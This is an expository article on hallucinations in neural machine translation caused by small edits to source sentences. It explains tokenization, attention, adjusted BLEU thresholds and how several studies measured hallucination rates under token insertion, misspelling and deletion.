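# Hallucinations in machine translation caused by small changes to the source sentence

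## How a translation model uses its source, and what counts as a hallucination

Neural machine translation uses a neural network, trained on pairs of matching sentences, to translate text from one language into another. Occasionally, the system produces fluent output that has nothing to do with the sentence it received. Researchers call this a hallucination, and a small edit to a sentence that the system translates well can cause one. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) give an English-to-Chinese example in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*. The source sentence (the text that goes into the model) says that Republicans Abroad are holding no similar election and will have no delegates at the convention, and adds that recent elections have emphasised the value of each vote. The model translated this well until five letters were removed,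 leaving "Repulicans", "ar", "runing", "simila", and "o" in place of "of". The edited text is still easy for an English reader to follow, but the model's new output is about administrators having the right to keep or delete anything in the comments they oversee.

This was a good model for its type. It had learned from 18 million sentence pairs, and its quality score was close to that of comparable published systems. However, Xu and colleagues selected the example by editing 50,000 sentences and keeping those whose translations collapsed.

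The finding goes back to *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Lee, Firat, Agarwal, Fannjiang and Sussillo, 2018), which introduced the term for translations "completely untethered from the source material". Lee and colleagues perturbed source sentences, or made small deliberate edits to them, by inserting a single token. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021), Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt showed that even common tokens can cause hallucinations, using tokens from the hundred most common in the training text.

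### Tokens, and what a misspelling does to them

Before a model processes a sentence, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Every token in the model's vocabulary has a list of numbers, called a vector, and the model takes these vectors as its input. The vocabulary is fixed, so the model has difficulty with words outside it. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, noted that vocabularies at the time were typically limited to 30,000 to 50,000 words, and proposed a method called byte pair encoding to get around this limit.

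The procedure starts with every word split into characters. It finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in the training text, merges that pair into one new symbol, and repeats for as many rounds as the designer chooses. In a toy vocabulary of "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", the merges soon produce "low" and the word-ending "er". The procedure can then represent "lower", which is not in the vocabulary, as "low" and "er". Xu and colleagues ran 32,000 merges for each language.

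Common words end up as single tokens under this scheme, while rare strings, including most misspelled words, remain in fragments. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) lists what several tokenizers do when "doctor" becomes "doctro". GPT-4o's tokenizer produces two tokens instead of one, "doct" and "ro", while Llama 3.2's produces "do", "ct" and "ro". The model no longer receives the vector for "doctor" and has to work out the word from pieces it has seldom or never met in that order.

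To measure the harm, Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen language models that differ only in their tokenizers and gave them easy multiple-choice questions. English typos lowered accuracy by 8 to 24 per cent of its original level, depending on the tokenizer. The models answered questions rather than translating, so these figures show that fragments do some harm but don't measure hallucination. A typo can also cause errors without splitting a word into fragments. Changing "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week made six of the fourteen models fail, although both words are single tokens.

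### From source sentence to translation

The standard translation model has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder converts each source token into a vector that also carries some information about the surrounding words. The decoder generates the translation one token at a time.

Attention connects the encoder and decoder. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) introduced it in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* so that a model would no longer have to compress a whole sentence into one fixed-length vector. Before producing each token, the decoder scores every source position for its relevance to the current step, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the encoder's vectors. In one of their English-to-French examples, the decoder has to translate "the" in "the man". The correct French article depends on the noun, and the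 decoder puts weight on both words and correctly produces "l'". Attention from decoder to encoder is now called cross-attention.

The whole arrangement computes one quantity, over and over:

p(y_t | y_<t, x)

Here x is the source sentence, y_t is the token at step t, and y_<t is the target prefix, the part of the translation already produced. The expression is the probability of each possible next token, given the source and the prefix. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a translation gives the probability of the complete translation, p(y | x). Training adjusts the model to make the translations in its training data more probable.

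Without x, the formula becomes p(y_t | y_<t), a language model that predicts the next word from the words before it. A translation model therefore contains most of what it needs to write the target language without a source. The formula does not set a minimum on how much x must affect the prediction. If replacing a garbled source with a different sentence would hardly change the decoder's probabilities, then p(y_t | y_<t, x) is nearly equal to p(y_t | y_<t), and the decoder writes whatever is likely in the target language. The result is grammatical because the preceding target words are largely enough to determine grammar. It also tends to continue with similar content, because each token produced joins the prefix for the next step. After a clause saying that administrators have the right to keep or delete something, "comments" is a reasonable next word whatever the English sentence was about.

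Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured this balance using layerwise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the network and divides it into a share due to the source and a share due to the target prefix. The two shares sum to one. The first token has no prefix, so its source contribution is one by definition. The source contribution then declines as the prefix grows, even in ordinary translation. When Voita and colleagues forced the decoder to continue from the opening of an unrelated sentence, the source contribution fell sharply at every position, and a single wrong token was enough to cause the drop.

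That experiment imposed the wrong prefix from outside. When Xu and colleagues applied the same method to hallucinations that a model had produced by itself after a perturbation, they found the source contribution slightly higher than in the good translations. The formula allows for a decoder that drifts away from its source, but such drift is not an established explanation for every hallucination, because a model can also rely heavily on its source and use it badly.

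### Choosing the words, and scoring them

A search procedure uses the model's probabilities to choose a sentence. Greedy search takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search extends several partial translations at each step and keeps the best few.

Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.6 as the first token and "A" a probability of 0.4, and the best continuation has a probability of 0.5 after "The" and 0.9 after "A". Greedy search commits to "The" and ends with 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Beam search with a beam of two also follows "A" and finds 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Xu and colleagues used a beam of four. Both methods rely on the model's own probabilities, with no independent check against the source. If those probabilities depend little on the source, a wider search can find text that is more probable but still irrelevant.

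Most of this literature scores translations with BLEU, which counts how many words and short word sequences two texts share. It gives no extra credit for repeating a matching word, and it penalizes output that is too short. Scores run from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply them by 100. High scores are rare because two competent translators seldom choose the same words, so a system that scores around 30 on the 100-point scale may still be usable.

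Misspellings usually have a mild effect on BLEU measured over a whole test set. Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, put real spelling mistakes into German sentences and translated them into English. The score fell from 34.2 to 32.7 with mistakes in about 2 per cent of the tokens, and to 12.5 with mistakes in 39 per cent. Such averages can easily hide a single sentence whose translation has become unrelated text, so researchers looking for hallucinations score each sentence separately, comparing the model's output before the edit with its output after it. A score near zero means that the two outputs share almost no words. Some researchers use adjusted BLEU, which counts only single words and word pairs, and work on many languages often uses a multilingual variant called spBLEU.

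### Three families of model

The 2018 experiments were mainly on recurrent networks. A recurrent model processes a sentence's tokens in order and passes a running state from each token to the next, so an early token's effect on that state carries over to later tokens.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, which replaces the running state with attention. In the encoder, source tokens exchange information directly through self-attention. The decoder applies self-attention to the target prefix and, in every layer, cross-attention to the encoder's output. Cross-attention is the decoder's only access to the source. Its result is added to the information the decoder already has about the prefix, so that information remains available even when cross-attention contributes nothing useful. Raunak and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both worked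 with Transformers of this kind.

A prompted language model, such as ChatGPT, is a general text predictor that translates because the user asks it to. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this kind of model with M2M-100, a family of conventional Transformers trained on 7.5 billion sentences of parallel text. The prompted model learns mainly from ordinary text and doesn't need matched translations. It usually has no separate encoder, so the instruction, the source sentence and the translation so far form one sequence, and the same self-attention covers all of it.

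Unusual token sequences seem to disrupt these models less, at least after further training. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) gave language models text split into single characters. Models that had only been pretrained could not continue it coherently, but instruction-tuned versions did much better. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) attributes this partly to the early layers, where the model reassembles whole words from the characters. Neither result concerns translation directly, but both are reasons not to assume that a dropped letter affects a current model as it did the one in the Republicans Abroad example.

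### What counts as a hallucination

Later work has mostly followed the definitions given by Raunak and colleagues. A *hallucination under perturbation* is a drastically different or worse translation that appears after the source sentence is perturbed, when the model had translated the unedited sentence acceptably. A *natural hallucination* occurs on an unedited source sentence. Natural hallucinations are rare in translation, which is a large part of why researchers began provoking hallucinations with edits. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that they may be rare because translation leaves less room for invention than tasks such as summarising.

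Hallucinations can also be classified by what the output looks like. A *detached hallucination* is largely fluent but has little or no relation to the source. In an example from Raunak and colleagues, a German sentence about the need for rigorous controls was translated as a declaration that blood alone moves the wheel of history. An *oscillatory hallucination* is an inadequate translation that repeats words or phrases the source does not repeat. In their example, the source says that a factory's output had reached 30 million pizzas in 1995, but the translation repeats "the us" and never mentions pizza. Raunak and colleagues drew this distinction for natural hallucinations, but Xu and colleagues also found fluent and repetitive output among their perturbed sentences.

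Hallucinations vary in how detached they are from the source. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) had professional translators annotate 3,415 translations and found that many fluent hallucinations keep some of the source's content. For example, a complaint about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm became a description of a hotel in the centre of Stockholm. They call this "strongly detached", and call output with no connection to the source "fully detached".

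Researchers agree less on which other errors count as hallucinations. Lee and colleagues counted translations that broke off early and outputs that copied the source. Raunak and colleagues excluded both, and Guerreiro, Voita and Martins also exclude mistranslated names and dates because they consider these attempts to translate part of the source. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), a study of Sinhala-to-English translation, uses their terms but classifies swapped names and altered numbers as strong detachment. For prompted models, *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) extends the term further to include refusals and answers in the wrong language. Hallucination rates from these studies therefore cannot be compared directly.

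Hallucination under perturbation is defined by comparing the translations of a sentence before and after a small change. The usual automatic tests don't check whether the second translation is detached from the source, as Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge. A translation that stops after three words can therefore be wrongly counted as a hallucination. So can a copy of the English source, unless the researchers screen out copies, as Xu and colleagues did.

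## The test: edit the source, translate again, compare

Lee and colleagues found that "a simple search" was enough to produce hallucinations. They translated a sentence, inserted a token into it, translated it again with the same model and measured how much the output had changed. Most later studies of hallucinations under perturbation use the same method. But they edit the source in different ways, set different thresholds and don't all compare the new translation with the same text, so their counts measure somewhat different things.

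### The original procedure

The procedure needs a test set in which each source sentence comes with a reference, a translation written by a person. *Hallucination*, an online summary of this research, describes the steps, and Raunak and colleagues print their own version as pseudocode:

1. The model translates the source sentence.
2. Adjusted BLEU compares this first translation with the reference. The sentence stays in the experiment only if the score is above 0.09.
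3. The researchers insert one token into the source sentence.
4. The model translates the edited sentence.
5. Adjusted BLEU compares the new translation with the first translation. A score below 0.01 counts as a hallucination.

The test then repeats steps 3 to 5 with other tokens. Lee and colleagues used the 100 most common tokens, the 100 least common, 100 drawn at random from the rest, and punctuation marks. They inserted the tokens at the beginning of the sentence, at the end, just before the end, or at a random place in the middle.

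The 0.09 limit in step 2 excludes poor first translations. If the first translation is already unrelated to the source, a further change in the output shows little about the effect of the edit. According to *Hallucination*, Lee and colleagues chose 0.09 because poor translations tended to score no higher than that. The limit is low enough that a ten-word translation passes, with a score of 0.12, if it shares only four words and two word pairs with a reference of the same length.

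The 0.01 limit in step 5 is the threshold for deciding that a translation has collapsed. It applies to a comparison between two outputs of the same model, not between an output and the reference. The two outputs should be nearly identical if the inserted token has little effect.

### Adjusted BLEU, with numbers

BLEU is built from precisions. The precision p₁ is the share of words in the output that also occur in the comparison text, p₂ is the same share for pairs of neighbouring words, and so on. Ordinary BLEU combines p₁ to p₄ with equal weights. Adjusted BLEU stops at pairs:

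adjusted BLEU = BP × p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂

BP is BLEU's usual brevity penalty. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the comparison text and exp(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where c is the output's length and r is the comparison text's length.

Published accounts give different weights. *Hallucination* gives w₁ = 1.0 and w₂ = 0.8, while *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2021), which uses the score for another purpose, attributes weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to Lee and colleagues. Because precisions are never above 1, larger exponents lower the score and make an output more likely to fall below 0.01.

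Suppose the reference is "the committee will meet again on Tuesday to discuss the budget" and the model's first translation leaves out "again". All ten words of the translation occur in the reference, and so do eight of its nine pairs of adjacent words. The brevity penalty is exp(1 − 11/10) = 0.905. With weights of 1.0 for single words and 0.8 for pairs, the score is 0.905 × 1 × (8/9)^0.8 = 0.82, and the sentence easily passes the quality threshold.

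Suppose the researchers edit the source and get one of three possible new translations. If the new translation shares no word pair with the first, p₂ is zero and so is the whole score. Many BLEU programs avoid such zeros by smoothing. One common method treats the first sequence length with no matches as having half a match. The table shows the scores with and without this smoothing.

| New translation | Words shared | Pairs shared | Weights 1.0 and 0.8, no smoothing | Weights 1.0 and 0.8, smoothed | Weights 0.8 and 0.2, smoothed |
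|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I would like to thank you for your attention" | 1 of 9 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0.011 | 0.089 |
| "panel members gather this Tuesday for budget talks" | 2 of 8 | 0 of 7 | 0 | 0.024 | 0.15 |
| "the committee will not meet on Tuesday to discuss the budget" | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

Without smoothing, the test flags both the unrelated sentence and the faithful paraphrase. With smoothing, it flags neither, though the unrelated sentence scores just above the threshold when the weights are 1.0 and 0.8. The translation with the opposite meaning never comes close to the threshold. A collapse threshold of 0.01 therefore means little unless a paper also gives its weights and smoothing.

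False alarms caused by paraphrase are probably uncommon, because a model that translates nearly the same sentence twice usually reuses most of its wording. When Guerreiro and colleagues had people check 223 outputs flagged by their version of the test, the annotators judged only 10 to be correct translations.

### Later versions

Raunak and colleagues kept both thresholds but changed the edits. Lee and colleagues had inserted tokens after the tokenizer split the text into fragments, so an inserted token could be a fragment of a word. Raunak and colleagues inserted whole words before the splitting, which is closer to what a person might type. They made insertions only at the start of the sentence and used a set of 30 common tokens.

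Xu and colleagues used misspellings and wrongly capitalised words as well as insertions. They measured with ordinary BLEU and set the thresholds at 0.3 and 0.03 after inspecting outputs by hand. These thresholds can't be compared directly with 0.09 and 0.01, because ordinary BLEU also counts sequences of three and four words and gives lower scores to the same text. They took their source sentences from the model's training data and kept only those 30 tokens long.

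Shi, Grissom and Trinh (2022), in *Rare but Severe Neural Machine Translation Errors Induced by Minimal Deletion*, removed one character or one word at a time instead of adding text. Their models processed text character by character, so a deletion could not change how a tokenizer split a word. They deleted the first character of each sentence, restored it, deleted the second, and so on through the whole sentence. A sentence qualified if the translation of its unedited version scored above 0.5, and a deletion became a candidate error if it lowered the score below 0.1. They then sorted the candidates by hand.

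Guerreiro and colleagues compared several models across 31 languages. To test all the models on the same sentences, they kept only those for which every model scored above 9 spBLEU on the 100-point scale, ranked these by average score and took the top 20 per cent. Choosing sentences separately for each model, based on what it translates well, would have given stronger models a larger and probably harder set. They counted a hallucination when the translation of an edited sentence scored below 3. With this filter, as they point out, a model's hallucination rate depends on which other models are in the comparison. Adding a weak model removes sentences for all the others. The filter also left too few Tamil sentences to test, so they dropped the language. The test is of little use for languages that a model translates badly to begin with.

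Guerreiro and colleagues also tested the models on errors that arise more naturally. They used a speech recognition program to transcribe recordings of the test sentences, then had the models translate the transcripts, mistakes included. They discarded about 3 per cent of the transcripts, which had too many mistakes to count as small edits.

| Study | Edit | Quality threshold | Collapse threshold | New translation compared with |
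|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | One token inserted, at several positions | Adjusted BLEU above 0.09 | Adjusted BLEU below 0.01 | First translation |
| Raunak and colleagues | One common word inserted at the start | Adjusted BLEU above 0.09 | Adjusted BLEU below 0.01 | First translation |
| Xu and colleagues | Misspellings, capitals, or one token at the start | BLEU above 0.3 | BLEU below 0.03, copies of the source excluded | First translation |
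| Shi and colleagues | Each character or word deleted in turn | BLEU above 0.5 | BLEU below 0.1, then sorting by hand | Reference |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Misspellings, capitals, one token at the start, or speech transcripts | spBLEU above 9 for every model, then the top 20 per cent | spBLEU below 3 | Reference |

The last column shows whether the test measures change, by comparing the new translation with the first one, or quality, by comparing it with the reference. A new translation that differs from the first still passes the quality test if it is just as close to the reference. The two methods usually agree when the new translation is unrelated to the source, because it will then resemble neither the first translation nor the reference. They can disagree when the first translation barely met the quality threshold, because the model may then produce a different and better translation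 after the edit. This is a real possibility when the threshold is as low as 0.09.

Three other papers depart further from the test's original use, and only the first measures hallucinations under perturbation as defined here. *An Empirical Study of Translation Hypothesis Ensembling with Large Language Models* (2023) applies the version by Guerreiro and colleagues to two prompted models, LLaMA and Alpaca, translating from English into Czech and Ukrainian. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) uses thresholds of 20 and 3 BLEU but edits the target prefix instead of the source, adding the token for an unknown word. *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations* (2022) makes no edit and counts a translation as a natural hallucination if its adjusted BLEU against the reference is below 0.01.

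It is hard to say how much the choice of quality threshold affects the results. Guerreiro and colleagues checked whether sentences with better first translations were less likely to fail, and found correlations between −0.03 and −0.01, which they describe as weak. But these correlations don't rule out a substantial effect, because any correlation with a very rare event is bound to be small. If one edited sentence in a thousand fails, a correlation of −0.03 would mean that the first translations of the failing sentences scored, on average, almost a standard deviation below the others.

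### What the test wrongly includes and what it misses

A new translation with a low score may still be related to the source. The most direct evidence comes from Shi and colleagues, who looked at every candidate. In one experiment, they deleted single characters from English sentences, translated the edited sentences into Chinese, and found 96 candidates. In 78 of these, the model had only mistranslated a word. Ten outputs copied English text, five left out part of the source, and three were unrelated to it.

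One of the mistranslated words shows how a small error can lead to such a low score. The source was a title, "Occupational health and occupational risks", and the deletion turned "health" into "heath". The model wrote the Chinese for "occupational ethics and occupational dangers". Of the five words in this output, only the two instances of "occupational" match the reference, and no pair of neighbouring words does. The model's words for "and" and "dangers" are reasonable alternatives to those in the reference, so "ethics" is the only real mistake. But BLEU doesn't count synonyms as matches, and such a short text has few other words to match.

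The proportion of false alarms must depend heavily on the sentences and thresholds. Shi and colleagues used a collapse threshold of 0.1, and their printed examples are short titles from United Nations documents. Guerreiro and colleagues used longer sentences from Wikipedia and a lower threshold, and their annotators found detached content in 87 per cent of the flagged outputs.

Copies of the source also score near zero, because an untranslated English sentence shares almost nothing with a Chinese one. Xu and colleagues screened them out with a third comparison, discarding an output if its BLEU score against the edited source was 0.5 or higher. This catches exact copies but can miss garbled ones. When Shi and colleagues removed the space from "Christian Peace Action Groups" to make "Christian PeaceAction Groups", their model produced "Christian Peaction Groups". This obvious copy shares no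 word pair with the edited source, so the filter would not discard it. The problem should be smaller in the 30-token sentences that Xu and colleagues used, because many words would still match even if a few were garbled.

Refusals and output in the wrong language fail for the same reason as copies. For example, when Guerreiro and colleagues inserted "it" before an English sentence about the history of Luxembourg, ChatGPT replied in Vietnamese that the sentence was in English and could not be translated into Vietnamese.

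A truncated translation can fail the test even when every word in it is right. If the new translation is just the opening words of the first one, both precisions are 1 and the score equals the brevity penalty, exp(1 − r/c). This drops below 0.01 when the new translation is less than about 18 per cent as long as the first, so the first five words of a 30-word translation would count as a hallucination. With a threshold of 0.1, the limit is about 30 per cent.

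Under the broader definition that Lee and colleagues used, copies and truncated outputs count as hallucinations. Raunak and colleagues define natural hallucinations more narrowly, but their test for hallucinations under perturbation does not filter out copies or truncated outputs.

The edit can also change the correct translation. Inserting a comma into a long sentence hardly changes it, but deleting either word from "Maternal breastfeeding", one of the titles in the study by Shi and colleagues, removes half the source. A perfect translation of the remaining word would score badly against the original reference.

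With prompted models, the output can also change by chance. Beam search gives the same translation every time, so any change in the output must come from the edit. Guerreiro and colleagues ran ChatGPT with its default settings, under which it chooses words partly at random. Almost all of its hallucinations disappeared when they sampled the model again. Their detection rules don't involve translating the unedited sentence several times, so we can't tell from them how often the model would have failed without any edit.

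The test also misses hallucinations. Sentences that fail the quality threshold are excluded from the experiment, and the "will not meet" example shows that a serious error can leave most of the words unchanged. Even a completely unrelated translation can go undetected, because long sentences in the same language nearly always share some common words. Suppose two unrelated 20-word translations share four words and one pair of adjacent words, such as "of the". With weights of 1.0 and 0.8, adjusted BLEU is 0.2 × (1/19)^0.8, or 0.019, almost twice the collapse threshold. Unsmoothed ordinary BLEU would be zero because the translations share no four-word sequence. The version of the test used by Xu and colleagues can therefore catch outputs that the original procedure would miss.

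### Failures per edit and failures per sentence

The test produces one verdict per edit, and there are two common ways to turn these verdicts into a rate. The per-edit rate is the share of edits that fail. The per-sentence rate is the share of sentences that fail at least once. The two rates can differ more when each sentence receives more edits.

If each edit fails with probability p, independently of the others, a sentence survives n edits with probability (1 − p)^n. The share of sentences that fail at least once is therefore

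1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that withstands 199 of every 200 edits (p = 0.5 per cent) would still fail on about 78 per cent of the sentences if the researchers tried 300 tokens on each (n = 300).

This is why per-sentence figures from the early research look alarming. *Hallucination* reports that Lee and colleagues could make a recurrent model hallucinate on 73 per cent of test sentences. That is about 600 times the rate in the experiment described above, where Shi and colleagues report severe errors for 0.12 per cent of character deletions. But if each sentence had received 300 independent edits, a rate of 0.44 per cent per edit would have been enough to produce the 73 per cent, and that is less than four times the rate Shi and colleagues report. Differences in models, edits or thresholds could explain the remaining gap.

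The formula illustrates the size of the effect, but it cannot reliably convert one published rate into the other, because failures are not independent. Some sentences fail much more easily than others. Raunak and colleagues tried 30 tokens on each of 100 training sentences, chosen because the model had memorised them, and recorded 431 hallucinations spread over 51 sentences. Assuming that all 100 sentences passed the quality threshold, the per-edit rate was about 14 per cent. If failures were independent at that rate, about 99 of the 100 sentences should have failed at least once. Instead, 49 never failed, and the others failed on eight or nine tokens each on average.

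When sentences differ in this way, the formula gives an upper limit. In the most extreme case, 1 per cent of sentences fail after every edit and the rest never fail. Both rates are then 1 per cent, however many edits the researchers try. For 300 edits, the formula gives 95 per cent as the share of sentences that fail at least once.

Choosing one rate over the other can reverse a conclusion. Shi and colleagues trained one English-to-Chinese model on a million sentence pairs and another on ten million. With more training data, the rate of severe errors fell slightly, from 0.12 to 0.11 per cent of character deletions, and they conclude that more data may help. But the second model also had more sentences that passed the quality threshold, and these were longer, with an average of 59 possible deletions each instead of 42. The number of severe errors per sentence rose, from 18 in 351 sentences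 to 33 in 506. The per-edit rate is the relevant one for someone who makes a single typing mistake in a sentence, and by that measure the second model is very slightly safer. It is worse if the question is how many errors an exhaustive search would find in a typical sentence.

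## Which edits cause hallucinations, and how often

Between 2018 and 2023, several groups tested which edits cause hallucinations in translation models built for a single language pair. Most current models are much larger, so these results describe an earlier generation. The reported rates range from 73 per cent of sentences to about one in 14,000 deletions. Much of that range comes from how many edits each group tried per sentence.

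### Inserted tokens in the 2018 models

Lee and colleagues worked mainly with a recurrent network that translated German into English. According to *Hallucination*, its encoder had one layer that processed the sentence in both directions, and its decoder had two layers and used attention. The network hallucinated on 73 per cent of test sentences with greedy search and on 48 per cent with beam search.

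Beam search probably helped more than these per-sentence rates suggest. If all insertions were equally risky, the risk of each one would have to halve for the share of failing sentences to fall from 73 to 48 per cent. Beam search possibly helps because it keeps alternatives that may prove better a few tokens later, while greedy search cannot undo a bad token. But beam search also changes the translations of the unedited sentences, so it may change which sentences pass the quality threshold and enter the test.

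Lee and colleagues also compared hidden layers of 512 and 1,024 units, and vocabularies of 16,000 and 32,000 byte pair codes. They found a significant reduction in hallucinations with the larger vocabulary but not with the larger hidden layers. A larger vocabulary keeps more words whole, which may be why it helped.

Lee and colleagues state in their abstract that many common variants of the architecture are susceptible. They tested a very small Transformer, with two layers of 128 units, which scored 17.5 BLEU with greedy search, a little below the recurrent models. *Hallucination* reports that insertions made it hallucinate "on average" 15 per cent of the time, which presumably means in 15 per cent of sentences. On the same assumption of equal risk, a single insertion would be about an eighth as likely to make the Transformer hallucinate as the recurrent model with greedy search. The Transformer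 was neither larger nor better at translating, so those advantages cannot explain the difference. The architecture is the obvious explanation, though the two models' training settings may also have differed.

### Common words in front of ordinary sentences

Raunak and colleagues tested a six-layer Transformer with 42 million parameters, trained on about 160,000 German-English sentence pairs. They mainly studied sentences the model had memorised. For comparison, they drew a separate random sample of 100 other training sentences for each of three measures of memorisation.

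When the 30 common words were inserted one at a time, the model hallucinated on one random sentence in the first group, two in the second and four in the third. One sentence in the third group triggered hallucinations with two different words, bringing the total to eight. If every sentence passed the quality threshold, that is eight hallucinations from 9,000 insertions, or 0.09 per cent. In a stricter comparison, limited to sentences that at least four of the ten training runs had left out, the model never hallucinated on a random sentence.

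Most of the apparent improvement over the 15 per cent for the small Transformer of 2018 could come from the number of insertions tried per sentence. If that model received 300 insertions per sentence, a hallucination rate of about 0.05 per cent per insertion would be enough for 15 per cent of sentences to produce at least one hallucination. The two Transformers may therefore have been about equally sensitive to a single inserted token.

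The choice of sentence had a far larger effect. When Raunak and colleagues picked memorised sentences by comparing overlapping character sequences, they found 431 hallucinations in those sentences and only one in the matching random group. With their crudest measure, which only checked whether the output matched the reference exactly, the counts were 30 and 5. The gap varies widely with the measure, but the memorised sentences had more hallucinations each time.

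### Unknown tokens and the position of an insertion

Byte pair encoding has no token for a character that never appeared in the training text, so the model receives an unknown-word token instead. This token has the same vector whatever it replaces.

Tang, Fomicheva and Specia (2022) noticed in *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* that the worst translations from a Romanian-to-English Transformer, which hallucinated unusually often, tended to come from sentences containing an unknown token. In one example, the source sentence was about a journalist who founded a periodical called "Cugetul" in July 1996. The quotation mark before "Cugetul" was not in the model's vocabulary, and the model produced a sentence about a subparagraph of a European directive.

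To test whether unknown tokens caused such failures, Tang and colleagues took 200 sentences that had no unknown tokens and whose translations human raters had scored at least 85 out of 100. They inserted the unknown-word token at different positions in each sentence and measured BLEU between the new translation and the original one. For comparison, they inserted a frequent Romanian word, "e", at the same positions.

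The unknown token did much more damage than "e", but its effect was smaller when it appeared later in the sentence. At the worst position, the score was about 30 out of 100. With an Estonian-to-English model that was not prone to hallucination, the same edit never brought the score below about 50.

These scores measure how much the translations changed, not how many were hallucinations. An average of 30 could mean that most translations changed almost completely while the others stayed the same, or that nearly all of them changed moderately. It is also unclear why the Estonian model did better. Tang and colleagues note that the Romanian model had noisier training data, which is a likely cause, but the two models also translated different languages and different sentences.

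The experiment agrees with the usual reading of the 2018 results on position. Raunak and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues for the finding that inserting a token at the first position is the most reliable way to cause a hallucination. *Hallucination* first reports that insertions at the beginning caused the fewest hallucinations in the original model, but later calls a common token at the beginning the most reliable trigger. The second statement is more likely to be right, because it matches the account by Raunak and colleagues. Xu and colleagues also describe insertion at the beginning as a reliable trigger, but they cite the same earlier work. Neither group tried other positions, so their results are not further evidence that insertions at the beginning cause more hallucinations than insertions elsewhere.

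The Romanian experiment is informative because its model was a Transformer, which has no running state for an early token to disturb, so a position effect there needs another cause. One possible cause is that an insertion at the beginning moves every other token one place to the right, while an insertion at the end moves almost none. Transformers receive each token's position as part of their input, so this shift might matter. It cannot be the whole explanation, since "e" causes the same shift and did less harm.

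### Are rare tokens worse than common ones?

The unknown-word token is a special case, so the Romanian experiment does not show that rare tokens in general are especially likely to cause hallucinations. The rare tokens that Lee and colleagues inserted were in the vocabulary, so each had its own vector and at least some training. Tang and colleagues inserted no rare words of this kind and tested only one frequent word.

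The 2018 experiments compared common, mid-frequency and rare tokens, but *Hallucination* gives no percentages for each group. It says that a common token at the beginning is the most reliable trigger, which suggests that the token doesn't have to be rare. Raunak and colleagues chose common words to keep the edits plausible and did not test rare ones. Xu and colleagues inserted tokens from all the groups that Lee and colleagues had used, but report one combined count.

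There is good evidence that common words can cause hallucinations, and fairly good evidence that an unknown token does more damage than a frequent word in at least one fragile model. There is too little evidence to rank rare words against common ones.

### Insertions, misspellings and capital letters

Xu and colleagues tested insertions, misspellings and capitalization on sentences from the same pool of 50,000, using a single English-to-Chinese Transformer. They misspelled words by randomly deleting characters with a probability of 0.1. They capitalized the first letter of words with the same probability, because earlier work had found that this often caused severe errors.

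| Edit | Hallucinations found | As a share of 50,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| One token inserted at the beginning | 1,307 | 2.6% |
| Misspellings | 623 | 1.2% |
| Capitalised words | 270 | 0.5% |

The percentages in the last column are not true failure rates, because they are calculated from all 50,000 sentences, including those that failed the quality threshold. If only half of the sentences passed, the true rates would be twice as high. Xu and colleagues do not report how many passed, or how many edited versions they made of each sentence. If they made several, the rate per edit would be lower than the table suggests.

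Raunak and colleagues could easily make models hallucinate on memorised sentences, so this sample of training sentences may also fail more often than new text would. Some of the 2,200 outputs may be false alarms, because no human checked each one.

The ratios between the three counts are more informative than the percentages. All three types of edit started from the same sentences and first translations, so the missing denominator affects them equally if each sentence received the same number of edits of each type. On that assumption, insertions caused about twice as many hallucinations as misspellings and nearly five times as many as capital letters.

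This is striking because an insertion is in one respect the smallest of the three edits, since it leaves every original word intact. The misspellings usually affected several words. In the Republicans Abroad example, five of the 25 words lost a letter. However, the inserted token always went at the beginning, where insertions seem to do the most damage, while the misspellings and capitals could fall anywhere. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the type of edit with the effect of its position. Comparing an insertion before the first word with a misspelling of only that word would have separated the two effects.

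The count for capitals may be low because many common words already appear capitalised in the training text, since they can begin a sentence. "Election" is therefore likely to be a familiar token, while "electin" would be split into fragments. Some of the words chosen for capitalisation would also have had a capital already, so the edit would not have changed them.

### Deleting one character or one word

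The deletion study by Shi and colleagues comes closest to measuring the risk of a single typing mistake. It tested translation between Chinese and English in both directions, using models trained on one million or ten million sentence pairs from United Nations documents.

Of the severe errors in the table below, only the unrelated outputs are hallucinations under the narrower definition that Raunak and colleagues use.

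| Direction | Training pairs | Deleted | Deletions tried | Copied | Part missing | Unrelated | Severe errors per deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 1 million | Character | 14,722 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0.12% |
| English to Chinese | 10 million | Character | 30,079 | 33 | 0 | 0 | 0.11% |
| Chinese to English | 1 million | Character | 11,093 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0.05% |
| Chinese to English | 10 million | Character | 14,031 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.007% |
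| English to Chinese | 1 million | Word | 2,521 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0.32% |
| English to Chinese | 10 million | Word | 4,945 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0.18% |
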